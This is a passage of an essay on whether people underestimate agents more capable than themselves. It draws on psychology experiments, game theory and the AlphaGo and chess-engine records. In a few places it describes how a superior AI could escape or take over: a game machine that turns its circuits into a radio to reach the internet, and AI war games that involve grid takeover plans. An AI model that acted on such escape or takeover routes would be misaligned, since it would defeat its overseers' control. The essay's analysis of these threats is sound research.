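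Some people do much better. Engelmann and Gettys asked twelve psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good students. They listed about 33 ideas each, compared with twelve in an earlier study of the parking problem and another practical one. The graduate students knew the subject well, but they also outdid undergraduates on a problem where their expertise should have helped little. They scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different uses of an everyday object. Since people differ this much, the short lists can't be due to a limit that applies to every bounded reasoner.

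In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people generally judge an event more likely when a description "unpacks" it into specific ways it could happen. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100 per cent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 per cent. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although the four options together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

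People will probably give "the champion will find some way to win" a lower probability than they would after reading a list of ways to win, because the phrase doesn't name any of them. The higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 doctors in Tel Aviv to judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164 per cent, and each was higher than the frequency in published studies. Tversky and Koehler found that listing the ways an event could fail to happen makes it seem less likely, so a list of ways the champion might lose should lower estimates.

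Vivid possibilities can lead to overestimates outside experiments too. Slovic and colleagues recount that in the 1970s, scientists publicly raised the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. The frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Someone who has read many detailed stories about a machine outwitting its makers could likewise overestimate what machines can do.

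None of these experiments involved a superior agent, or anyone trying to outdo the people making the estimates. Missing an option could matter more when an agent is choosing among the options. Overlooking a fault that causes 1 per cent of car breakdowns makes the estimate wrong by 1 percentage point, but an agent may use an overlooked option every time if that option is better than all the others. The people in these experiments had no record to consult, but someone who knows that an agent is more capable can rely on its record instead of on a list of options, as the club player does with Deep Blue.

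### Options outside the observer's concepts

The Oklahoma students would have recognised most of the ideas they missed if someone had mentioned them. In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise the missed idea as a solution even if they were shown it. Yudkowsky's example is people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they didn't know the physics behind it. Adding the sketch to their list wouldn't raise their estimate of what later engineers could do.

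But people who can't tell whether a machine would work may also expect too much. In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever, and anyone who believed in it would have overestimated what later engineers could build. Yudkowsky chose his example with hindsight from among the inventions that worked, so it can't show whether underestimates are more common than overestimates.

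Observers may also be wrong about the limits on what an agent can do. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An observer could list every move in the game and still miss this option.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people "could not have dreamed of". As a human, he can't give an example of one, so he imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, these people get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to colonies to have more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain farms to them even afterwards.

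These ants would have underestimated how much satisfaction people could get from killing anteaters, and overestimated how well they themselves would fare. The argument about short lists applies only to the agent's success by its own standards. If observers overlook a plan that harms them, they will underestimate how well the agent does and overestimate how well everyone else does.

In another story, people are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, so many colonies die of a disease that people could have stopped. Such a rule makes the agent easier to predict because it limits the agent to options the observer can list, but it also prevents everything useful the agent could have done with the other options.

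Conitzer considers several reasons why the gap between AI and people might not be like the gap between people and ants. One is that people, with effort and help, might be able to understand whatever an AI discovers. Deutsch believes something similar, but Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He finds it more realistic that an AI might be vastly better than people at some things and worse at others. He also mentions possible evidence that human understanding has limits: after a century, physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. That seems weak support for strong uncontainability, since physicists can calculate which quantum devices will work without that grasp. The ant story illustrates what it would be like to lack the necessary concepts, but it doesn't establish whether people lack them.

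In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists, even with decades to think, have repeatedly missed serious alternatives to their theories, including some that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Like the battery engineers, scientists can choose only from the options that somebody has thought of.

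Stanford's cases are more impressive than a student's list of parking ideas, because the scientists were capable, had good reason to look hard, and worked in communities that criticised each other's theories. But later scientists thought of the alternatives, usually with the help of new evidence and without being more intelligent. This suggests ordinary oversight more than a permanent limit on what people can think of. A mistaken theory can also make a feat look easier than it is, so these failures don't all lead to underestimation.

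### Leaving room for what isn't on the list

The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. But what never occurs to one person may occur to another. In one of Gettys's experiments, people saw which classes a student had taken and listed the degree subjects the student might be studying. A single person's list had a 34 per cent chance of including the right subject. The chance was 43 per cent for groups of four who discussed the problem, and 54 per cent for the combined lists of four people who worked separately.

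An observer can also reserve some probability for options that nobody has listed. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of how a rational person's beliefs should change as their awareness grows. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities and gives them 60 and 40 per cent, then discovers a third and gives it 20 per cent. Under the theory, the first two fall to 48 and 32 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended the theory to people who expect to make discoveries and so give some probability in advance to things they can't yet describe.

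This keeps an observer's beliefs consistent, but it doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. To correct an underestimate, the observer must also put a value on options they can't describe. Suppose the best plan on the list is worth 10, and the observer reserves a 20 per cent probability that the agent has a better one. If the better plan would be worth 11, the estimate rises only to 10.2. If it would be worth 100, the estimate rises to 28. A value of 11 might be reasonable if plan values have a ceiling, and 100 if they follow a Pareto distribution, but the observer may not know which applies.

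People also tend to reserve too little probability for options they haven't thought of. In the experiment on cars, the category "all other problems" was such a reserve, and the students gave it 14 per cent when it should have had 47. Someone who knows this could reserve more, but without a way to work out how much, they might reserve too much and overestimate the agent.

Past results can help correct these low estimates. Gettys reports that when people listed possible explanations for some facts, the right one was on the list only about half the time. Someone facing a similar problem could assign a 50 per cent probability to explanations they haven't thought of, and would be about right on average even if they thought of no others.

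In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a more general formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind as an estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. If police have records of 100 burglaries, and 12 of the methods appear only once, the estimated chance that the next burglar will use a new method is about 12 per cent. The estimate assumes that future burglars will choose their methods much as past ones did. A capable burglar who knows which methods the police have on file has a reason to use a different one, so the real chance could be well above 12 per cent.

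## Experiments on imagining several minds, or a deeper-thinking one

Police trying to catch a burglar who avoids the methods they have on file should ask what the burglar thinks they expect, but the burglar may have anticipated that too. Psychologists call this reasoning about beliefs about other beliefs "recursive mindreading". If people lose track after a few steps, an agent that can follow more steps may often surprise them. People may also be unable to think about more than a few minds at once, which would make it harder to predict a company, a government or a group of AI agents.

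### Beliefs about beliefs

*The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016) describes an influential 1998 test by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall. They gave 77 students five short stories, then asked about facts and about what the characters thought of one another's thoughts. A later version of the test includes the statement that Henry knew Sam believed he knew where the post office was, which has three levels, not counting the reader's own belief. The students' errors on the questions about thoughts rose slowly up to four levels and then steeply at five. Errors on the factual questions didn't jump this way, so forgetting the story can't be the whole explanation.

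In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) found faults in this test. A reader could split 13 of its 50 questions about mental states into shorter chains and check each one separately, and the story did not answer another 7. They wrote four new stories with up to seven levels and filmed each one twice, once with actors and once with a storyteller. After watching a story, 66 students in Edinburgh chose which of two short videos was consistent with it. The students got about 90 per cent right, and their accuracy hardly changed from one level to seven, although they became less confident.

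Acted scenes are closer to everyday life than a narrator's description, but they did not always make the students more accurate. The hardest combination was an acted story followed by a narrated question. The clearest advantage of acting was in the effort students needed. They generally replayed the question videos more often as the number of levels rose, but not when actors performed questions about mental states.

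In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) replied that people could get many of these questions right without following the whole chain. They took a nine-level question from a similar study and cut the chain short in all 16 possible ways. Fourteen of the shortened questions had the same answer as the full one. More than half the questions in the Edinburgh study and the similar one could be answered correctly without following the whole chain.

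Wilson and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing is moved around a house and garden while different family members watch. The reader has to work out where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answer is the box where Peter left it. A reader who stops at where Gran thinks it is will choose Mum's study, and one who stops at where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is will choose the kitchen.

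People who got 80 per cent of the older five-level questions right got only 17 per cent of the new ones right. With seven answers to choose from, guessing would have given 14 per cent. In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered one group £10 for getting everything right, encouraged them to use pen and paper, and gave them easier questions leading up to the hard one. This group got 45 per cent right, against 15 per cent for a group without this help, and took 17 minutes on average instead of 7. The researchers can't tell which kind of help mattered, and the new stories were also harder in other ways, such as having more characters. But the result suggests that people can reason more deeply than they usually do if they have an incentive and enough time.

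With A people, L places and R levels, Wilson and colleagues count A × L × (A × L − L)^(R − 1) combinations of beliefs. Two people and two places give 4 combinations at level 1 and 64 at level 5. The drawing, with five people and seven places, gives about 21 million at level 5. Nobody has to go through them all, because the story establishes what each person saw. A short computer program that recorded who was watching at each move could answer the question immediately. People's difficulty with the question is therefore evidence about human memory and attention, not about every reasoner with limited resources.

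### Several people at once

Thinking about several people at once is a different task from following one long chain. Meyer, Spunt and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for social working memory from a parametric functional MRI study*, showed 16 people in a brain scanner the names of two, three or four of their friends and a trait, such as "funny". The participants had six seconds to mentally rank the friends on that trait before answering a true-or-false question, such as whether a particular friend was the second funniest. The researchers checked the answers against rankings the participants had given two weeks earlier.

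Participants were more accurate with two friends than with three or four. In the hardest condition they got fewer than 60 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50. This may make the limit look more severe than it is, because the amount of work grows faster than the number of friends, from two possible orders for two friends to 24 for four. Some of the errors may also have been changes of mind since the first ranking.

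The scans suggest that thinking about people doesn't rely only on general-purpose memory. Brain regions that people use to think about other minds usually become less active as a task gets harder, but in this experiment they became more active with each added friend. Still, ranking friends by how funny they are is a different task from seeing a situation from four points of view.

Krems, Dunbar and Neuberg (2016), in *Something to talk about*, looked for a limit in ordinary conversation. Earlier studies had found that a conversation rarely has more than four participants before it splits up. If the reason is that people can't keep track of more minds, then discussing what an absent person thinks or wants should use up one of the places. Research assistants approached groups talking on a university campus and asked them to repeat their latest exchange. The analysis covered 175 groups:

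| Topic of the conversation | Average number of people on campus | Average number of speakers in ten Shakespeare plays |
|---|---|---|
| What an absent person thinks or wants | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| Facts about an absent person | 3.06 | 3.34 |
| No absent person | 3.43 | 3.51 |

The difference between the first two rows counts against two other explanations. If groups stayed small because people couldn't hear one another, the topic wouldn't matter. If the limit were on remembering facts, an absent person should take up a place whether or not the speakers discussed that person's thoughts.

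However, nobody assigned people to groups or topics. Two close friends may be more willing than a group of four to discuss what a third friend secretly wants, which would produce the same pattern even if memory imposed no limit. Shakespeare's characters also tend to confide in one another when few others are on stage.

Even if people can keep track of only three or four minds, they don't necessarily underestimate larger groups. Someone who loses track of a committee's members might expect it to reach a clever compromise or no decision at all.

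### Two-thirds of the average

Underestimation has a clearer meaning when the question is how far ahead an opponent will think. Suppose eight people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and someone who expects 22 picks 15. Ten of these steps from 50 bring the number below 1, and if everyone reasons without limit, everyone picks 0.

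Level-k reasoning is a model of how many steps people reason about each other before they stop. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at level k assumes that everyone else is at level k minus 1 and chooses the best reply. Level 1 therefore picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. In a related model, players expect others to be at a mixture of lower levels, with nobody at their own level or above.

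Both models assume that players underrate anyone who thinks as far ahead as they do. If eight level-2 players meet, each expects an average of about 33 and all of them pick 22. Guesses that cluster around 33 and 22 don't prove that the players held these beliefs about one another, because the models assume those beliefs from the start. One person may pick 22 because they can't think any further, while another may see that the reasoning leads to 0 but pick 22 because they expect that most people won't follow it.

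The second person may well be right. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 91 undergraduates play this game for a $10 prize, and the average guess was 35.1. Since a player's own number counts towards the average, the best reply to seven others who average m is 7m/11, which here is 22.3, so anyone who followed the logic all the way to 0 would have lost. The 18 per cent of students who guessed close to 22 had judged the others about right. The 25 per cent who guessed close to 33 seem to have underrated them, and the 8 per cent who guessed close to 15 seem to have overrated them.

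On these figures, underrating the other players was more common than overrating them. But the three groups make up only half of the students. Another 8 per cent chose 50 or a number just below it, and 41 per cent made guesses that fit none of the levels, so nobody can tell what most of these students believed about the others.

When people play the game repeatedly, their guesses move towards 0. Wilson and colleagues explain how this can happen without anyone thinking further ahead. If the last average was 35, a player can pick 23, and if everyone does so, the next average will be 23. After several rounds, players who reason only one step per round reach numbers that would take many steps in a single game. The record of past rounds makes up for their lack of depth, much as Deep Blue's record does for a club player.

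The game also shows that thinking further ahead isn't the same as being more capable. Among ordinary students, a player who picks 22 does better than one who picks 0. Players who all reason without limit, and know this about one another, are the easiest to predict, since they will all pick 0. Even skill at another strategy game may not help. Agranov and colleagues mention a study in which chess players guessed much the same as the general population.

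### Opponents with more training

In a second version of the experiment, Agranov and colleagues told 99 other undergraduates that their seven opponents were graduate students in economics with training in such games. The graduate students had played one another a few days before.

| Opponents | Average guess | Close to 33 | Close to 22 | Close to 15 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
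| Trained graduate students | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The undergraduates guessed lower against graduate students than against classmates, so they expected more of the graduates. This is a problem for the strictest reading of the level-k model, in which nobody imagines an opponent who thinks further ahead than they do. Agranov and colleagues suggest that a student might assume the graduates think one level deeper than the student does, and then pick the best reply to that. A student who would pick 22 against classmates would then expect the graduates to pick about 14, and would pick a number below 10.

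The average guess fell by much less than this, from 35.1 to 28.6. By the formula above, 28.6 is the best reply only to opponents who average 45. Trained students who knew they were playing one another are unlikely to have averaged that much, so the undergraduates probably adjusted too little on average. If the graduates averaged 20, for example, the best guess was about 13, and the 10 per cent of undergraduates who chose almost 0 expected too much of them.

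Some of this shortfall arises because students can't work out the best response, whatever they think of their opponents. Agranov and colleagues told a further 85 students that they were playing seven computers, each of which would choose at random. A single step of reasoning leads to a guess of about 32, but only 49 per cent chose a number near that. Students who can't work out how to respond when they know how their opponents will choose can't respond correctly to better opponents either. In another version, 54 students made separate guesses for every mixture of computer and graduate-student opponents. The average guess fell as graduates replaced computers, although a little more than half of the students seemed to be choosing at random.

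In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) offer an explanation of how people play against an opponent who can think further ahead than they can. In their model, people think ahead for as long as another step seems worth the effort. They use fewer steps than they have worked out against an opponent they consider weaker, but play at their own limit against one they consider stronger, because they have not worked out any further steps.

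They tested this with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20. Each player receives as many tokens as the number they named, and a player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 more. A player who hasn't thought about the opponent will name 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11.

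Suppose Carla can take three steps. She understands why an opponent might name 18, so she names 17. If her opponent takes six steps and names 14, Carla gets 17 tokens. Naming 13 would have earned her 33, including a bonus of 20. She will still name 17 against someone who can take nine steps, because her choice stops changing once opponents have passed her limit.

Carla may still know that she is outmatched, and could bet against herself and win. So her choice of 17 is evidence of how far she can think, but not of how highly she rates her opponent. The club player facing the champion is in the same position.

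Alaoui and Penta divided participants by degree subject or test score to vary what they believed about their opponents. Participants took more steps of reasoning when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated and when the bonus was larger. The effect of the bonus supports the idea that people often stop reasoning before they have to.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a version of the guessing game for money, against other people and against large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The same person tended to guess lower against the models than against people, mostly because more people chose 0. Those who chose 0 mentioned the models' ability to reason and, to the researchers' surprise, their willingness to cooperate. Choosing 0 is right only if the models also choose numbers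 close to 0, so these players risked overestimating how far the models would think ahead.

### Recognising better judgment

Carla knows that her opponents are better because the experimenters have told her. Without a label or a score, people have to judge ability from words and actions, and their own mistakes make that harder. The psychologist David Dunning argues in *Dunning Kruger Effect* that people who lack knowledge often can't see what they lack. The gaps that cause their errors also stop them from noticing when others choose more wisely.

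Suppose a judge answers ten true-or-false questions, gets six right, and then uses those answers to mark other people's papers. An expert who gets all ten right will agree with the judge on six and score six. Someone who guesses every answer will score five on average. The judge will see little difference between the two, and will give full marks only to people who share all the judge's mistakes. A judge who gets nine right would give the expert nine marks and the guesser an average of five.

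This error gives everyone who knows more than the judge too low a mark, and it lowers the expert's mark the most. It would affect a machine that marked papers this way as much as a person, so it is one of the few sources of underestimation that could apply to every bounded reasoner that judges others by its own answers.

Dunning and Jeremy Cone studied this problem in people and called it the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. They found that people were better at spotting peers who knew less than they did than peers who knew more. This fits the example, since a knowledgeable judge who disagrees with a weak answer is usually right and can often say what is wrong with it, but the disagreement looks the same to a weak judge who disagrees with a strong answer.

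Researchers dispute how much of Dunning's wider theory the evidence supports. In 2002 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that poor performers overrate themselves partly for statistical reasons. A very low score is often partly bad luck, so people's estimates of their own scores will be closer to the average than the scores are, even if everyone has the same insight into their abilities. This objection is about how people judge themselves, so it doesn't affect the example of the marked papers.

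The judge in the example cannot check the answers, but in practice people often can. A chess player who thinks a move is a blunder may change their mind when the game is over, or as soon as someone shows them the next three moves. People are therefore most likely to underrate a more capable agent when they see only its opinions, in a field where results come late or never.

### Imagining the roles and acting them

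People in a conflict are often told to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested this advice on real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. In an earlier set of tests, which Armstrong described on the website Knowledge at Wharton, participants read about five conflicts and predicted what the parties would decide, either by thinking about it or by acting out the conflict in the roles of the people involved. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) then asked people to imagine how each party would see the situation before predicting that party's decision.

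| Method | Conflicts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 5 | 27% |
| Game theorists' judgment | 5 | 28% |
| Students acting the roles | 5 | 61% |
| Naval postgraduates imagining every role | 9 | 31% |
| Students imagining every role | 9 | 33% |
| Students acting the roles | 9 | 60% |

Imagining every role hardly helped, since guessing would have been right about 28 per cent of the time in the nine conflicts. Acting the roles almost doubled the share of correct forecasts, although the actors were novices. In a follow-up study, Green gave game theorists three more conflicts of the types they prefer. The theorists did better than before, but across all eight conflicts they were still no more accurate than students who relied on their own judgment.

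These results fit the idea that one person can't keep several points of view in mind. Someone forecasting alone has to imagine what one side would do, how the other would respond, and how the first would react to that. In a role-play, each person takes only one point of view, and the replies come from people who care about their own side. This differs from pooling forecasts because nobody in the role-play has to make a forecast, and the group's decision is used as the forecast instead.

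But the comparison doesn't isolate memory as the cause. The actors also talked to one another, argued and felt pressure to settle, and any of these could have made their decisions more realistic. Researchers could test this by asking one person to play all the sides in turn, with notes and plenty of time. If that person did as well as a group, the difficulty of imagining every role would be mostly one of memory.

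The figures may also exaggerate how badly people predict conflicts in general. Unaided judgment did no better than chance, so the obvious guess was probably often wrong in these cases. And a wrong forecast of what the parties will decide doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster underestimated anyone. Someone who expects a strike that never happens may have overestimated the union or underestimated the negotiators.

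### War games with a part that nobody can play

Armed forces have long used role-play to test their plans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool*, high-ranking American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam during the Vietnam War. They found that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the government ignored the result.

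In *Role Playing* (2001), Armstrong advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that the match can be loose, since students with little knowledge of a conflict could stand in for the people who were in it. But students and generals all get tired, worry about losing face and can think only a few steps ahead, and an AI system far better than people at planning may have none of these traits.

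Several groups now run war games about advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin and other researchers developed, players act as governments and technology companies that compete to build it. People run the real governments and companies too, so Green and Armstrong's results give some reason to trust what the game shows about rivalry and mistrust among them. We have much less reason to trust a person's performance as the AI, because that player can only make moves they have thought of, which is the problem Campbell saw in Vinge's story.

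Game designers can get round this by letting an umpire announce that the AI has succeeded, without explaining how. The other players can then practise reacting, which may be valuable. But the game provides no evidence about what such a system could do, because the designers decided that in advance.

They can also assign the part to a team, let it see the other players' plans, and give it a day for each move while everyone else gets ten minutes. This imitates an agent that thinks faster and knows more, like the prisoner in Vinge's essay. Groups with enough time can play well above the level of most of their members. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move and advice from four strong young players. Most of them would have lost to him quickly on their own, but together they lasted 62 moves before he won.

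If such a team finds a plan that would work, a more capable agent could find it too, so defenders should expect at least that much from it. If the team finds nothing, the defenders have learned only that this team couldn't beat them. That doesn't prove they are safe, because a more capable agent might still succeed.

A game can also make the AI look too strong. An umpire may accept a plan for taking over a power grid because nobody in the room knows why it would fail. Dividing up the roles would make this error worse if five people were inventing attacks and no engineer was there to object. Green and Armstrong could compare each role-play with what the parties to the conflict had actually done. Players can't make that comparison for an agent that doesn't exist yet, so they can't learn whether they played it as too weak or too strong.

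## What people foresaw of machines that surpass them in games and mathematics

People can compare what they expected of chess, Go and mathematics programs with what those programs went on to do. They can't check a war game this way, because there is no superhuman planner to compare it with. In chess and Go, they can also measure how wrong their expectations were, because ratings measure each player's strength.

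Someone who watches a more capable program may not foresee its next move, may not recognise that the move is good after seeing it, or may accept that it is good but still not understand why after studying it. Vinge's Principle predicts only failures of foresight. Strong uncontainability also requires a failure of recognition, and Vinge's goldfish would never understand.

### Lee Sedol's forecast

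In October 2015 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Its next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 world titles. About two weeks before their match in March 2016, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016). Judging from the October games, he thought AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve. He added that the result of a match in a year or two would be hard to guess.

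The day before the first game he was a little more cautious, telling a press conference that he might lose a game "if I make a human mistake" (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*). AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, an average score of about 0.9 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. He scored 0.2 per game, which corresponds to a deficit of about 240. He therefore underestimated the program by roughly 600 points, though five games measure strength only loosely.

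His forecast was also more confident than his view of the October games justified. If AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him, so that he had a 60 per cent chance of winning each game, he would have won 5–0 or 4–1 only about a third of the time.

Part of the error probably came from the record he relied on. It was five months old, and AlphaGo had kept training since then. The games were also against a weaker player than Lee Sedol, and a clean sweep sets only a lower limit on the winner's strength, which might be a few hundred rating points above the loser's or a few thousand. So a forecaster can consult an agent's record, as the club player does with Deep Blue, and still underestimate the agent if it is improving or has never met a strong opponent. But this is a single forecast, by a competitor who may have wanted to sound confident.

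Once the match began, strong players also had trouble judging the positions. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that the commentators on the second game weren't sure who was winning, although Lee Sedol was more than ten points behind when he resigned. He said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading. When someone asked about AlphaGo's weaknesses, he replied that he obviously hadn't found them.

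### Move 37

The second game also included AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, according to Google DeepMind (2026), but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing this move at 1 in 10,000. According to an online exhibit from Google Arts & Culture, the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It is therefore a program's estimate of what human players would do, not a count of what they did in the same position.

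A 1 in 10,000 chance is less remarkable than it sounds. A Go board has more than 300 empty points at move 37. Suppose that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing on each of 200 of them. The player would then choose one of these points 2 per cent of the time, or about twice in a game in which they made 100 moves. Most such moves would be bad, so move 37 stands out because it was very good as well as very unlikely.

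Google DeepMind also gives odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. AlphaGo was clearly the stronger player over the match, so a brilliant move that nobody expected does not prove that the player who made it is the more capable one.

The commentators did not foresee move 37, and for a while they did not recognise how good it was. Lee Sedol said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Players have studied the move ever since. It helped them that a game of Go ends within hours and everyone can see who won. Someone who mistakes a good business plan for a bad one may not find out for years, or ever if nobody tries the plan.

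### How often people choose the engine's move

A count of ordinary moves is better evidence of how predictable stronger players usually are than a study of one famous move. Several research groups have measured how often people choose the same move as a strong chess program, called an engine.

These counts also test the method Yudkowsky would have used to guess Kasparov's move, which was to pick the move that looked best to himself. Someone who predicts an engine's moves this way will be right exactly as often as they would choose the same move as the engine.

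*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared the moves chosen by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with the moves people played in online games. The test used about half a million positions for each of nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900. It left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made in a hurry. Different versions of Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves. The strongest version tested matched about 41 per cent of the moves made by players rated 1900 and about 36 per cent of those made by players rated 1100.

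Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of players. They also tested Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and their own program Maia-2, which learned from human games to predict people's moves. The table shows the share of human moves that each program matched. For Stockfish and Leela, it uses the strongest versions they tested.

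| Players | Stockfish | Leela | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Master | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

A club player who guesses an engine's moves by choosing what they would play themselves will be right roughly 40 per cent of the time. Masters guess only a little better, although they would beat the club player in nearly every game.

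In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2023) uses data from official chess tournaments to plot how often players agree with the engine's first choice of move against their rating, and fits a straight line. The line reaches zero at a rating of about −1000 and 100 per cent at about 5400, which implies agreement of about 47 per cent for a player rated 2000 and 59 per cent for one rated 2800. The 2800 player would score about 0.99 points per game against the 2000 player, but would agree with the engine on only about one more move in eight.

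Many of the disagreements are over moves of similar value. Regan also measured how often a player's move is among the engine's top three, and his trend line implies about 72 per cent for players rated 2000 and 83 per cent for those rated 2800. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that people and programs agree more often when one move is much better than the rest, because that move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. The damaging disagreements are in positions where the only good move isn't obvious, and an average over all positions doesn't show how well people do in those.

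Equal strength isn't enough to predict an engine's moves either. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested chose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions. Stockfish agreed with a program that imitates human players rated 1900 in 46 per cent. But Regan, using his own settings, finds that the top engines agree 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

Weaker players are hard to predict as well. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3, the best program for predicting human moves, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Given both players' ratings and the previous positions, Maia-3 predicted only 57.1 per cent of the moves, even though any modern engine would easily beat these players. No program could reach 100 per cent, because two people with the same rating may play different moves in the same position.

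These figures fit Vinge's Principle, but they suggest that a gap in ability is not the main reason exact moves are hard to predict. They do not measure underestimation.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the concepts human players use correspond to patterns inside the program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

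Researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had examined, and searched for a simple pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger or consistently weaker in the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

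Most of these candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using a few example positions, and only if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. The filters removed more than 98 per cent of the candidates.

They then recruited four grandmasters, all past or present holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were.

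| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it seems to waste time. Three moves after the retreat, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

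The scores before training show a serious failure of foresight by some of the world's best players. But Schut and colleagues chose the puzzles because they contained ideas missing from human games. On Regan's line, a player rated 2800 agrees with an engine in ordinary positions more than twice as often, though the comparison is rough because the programs and settings differ.

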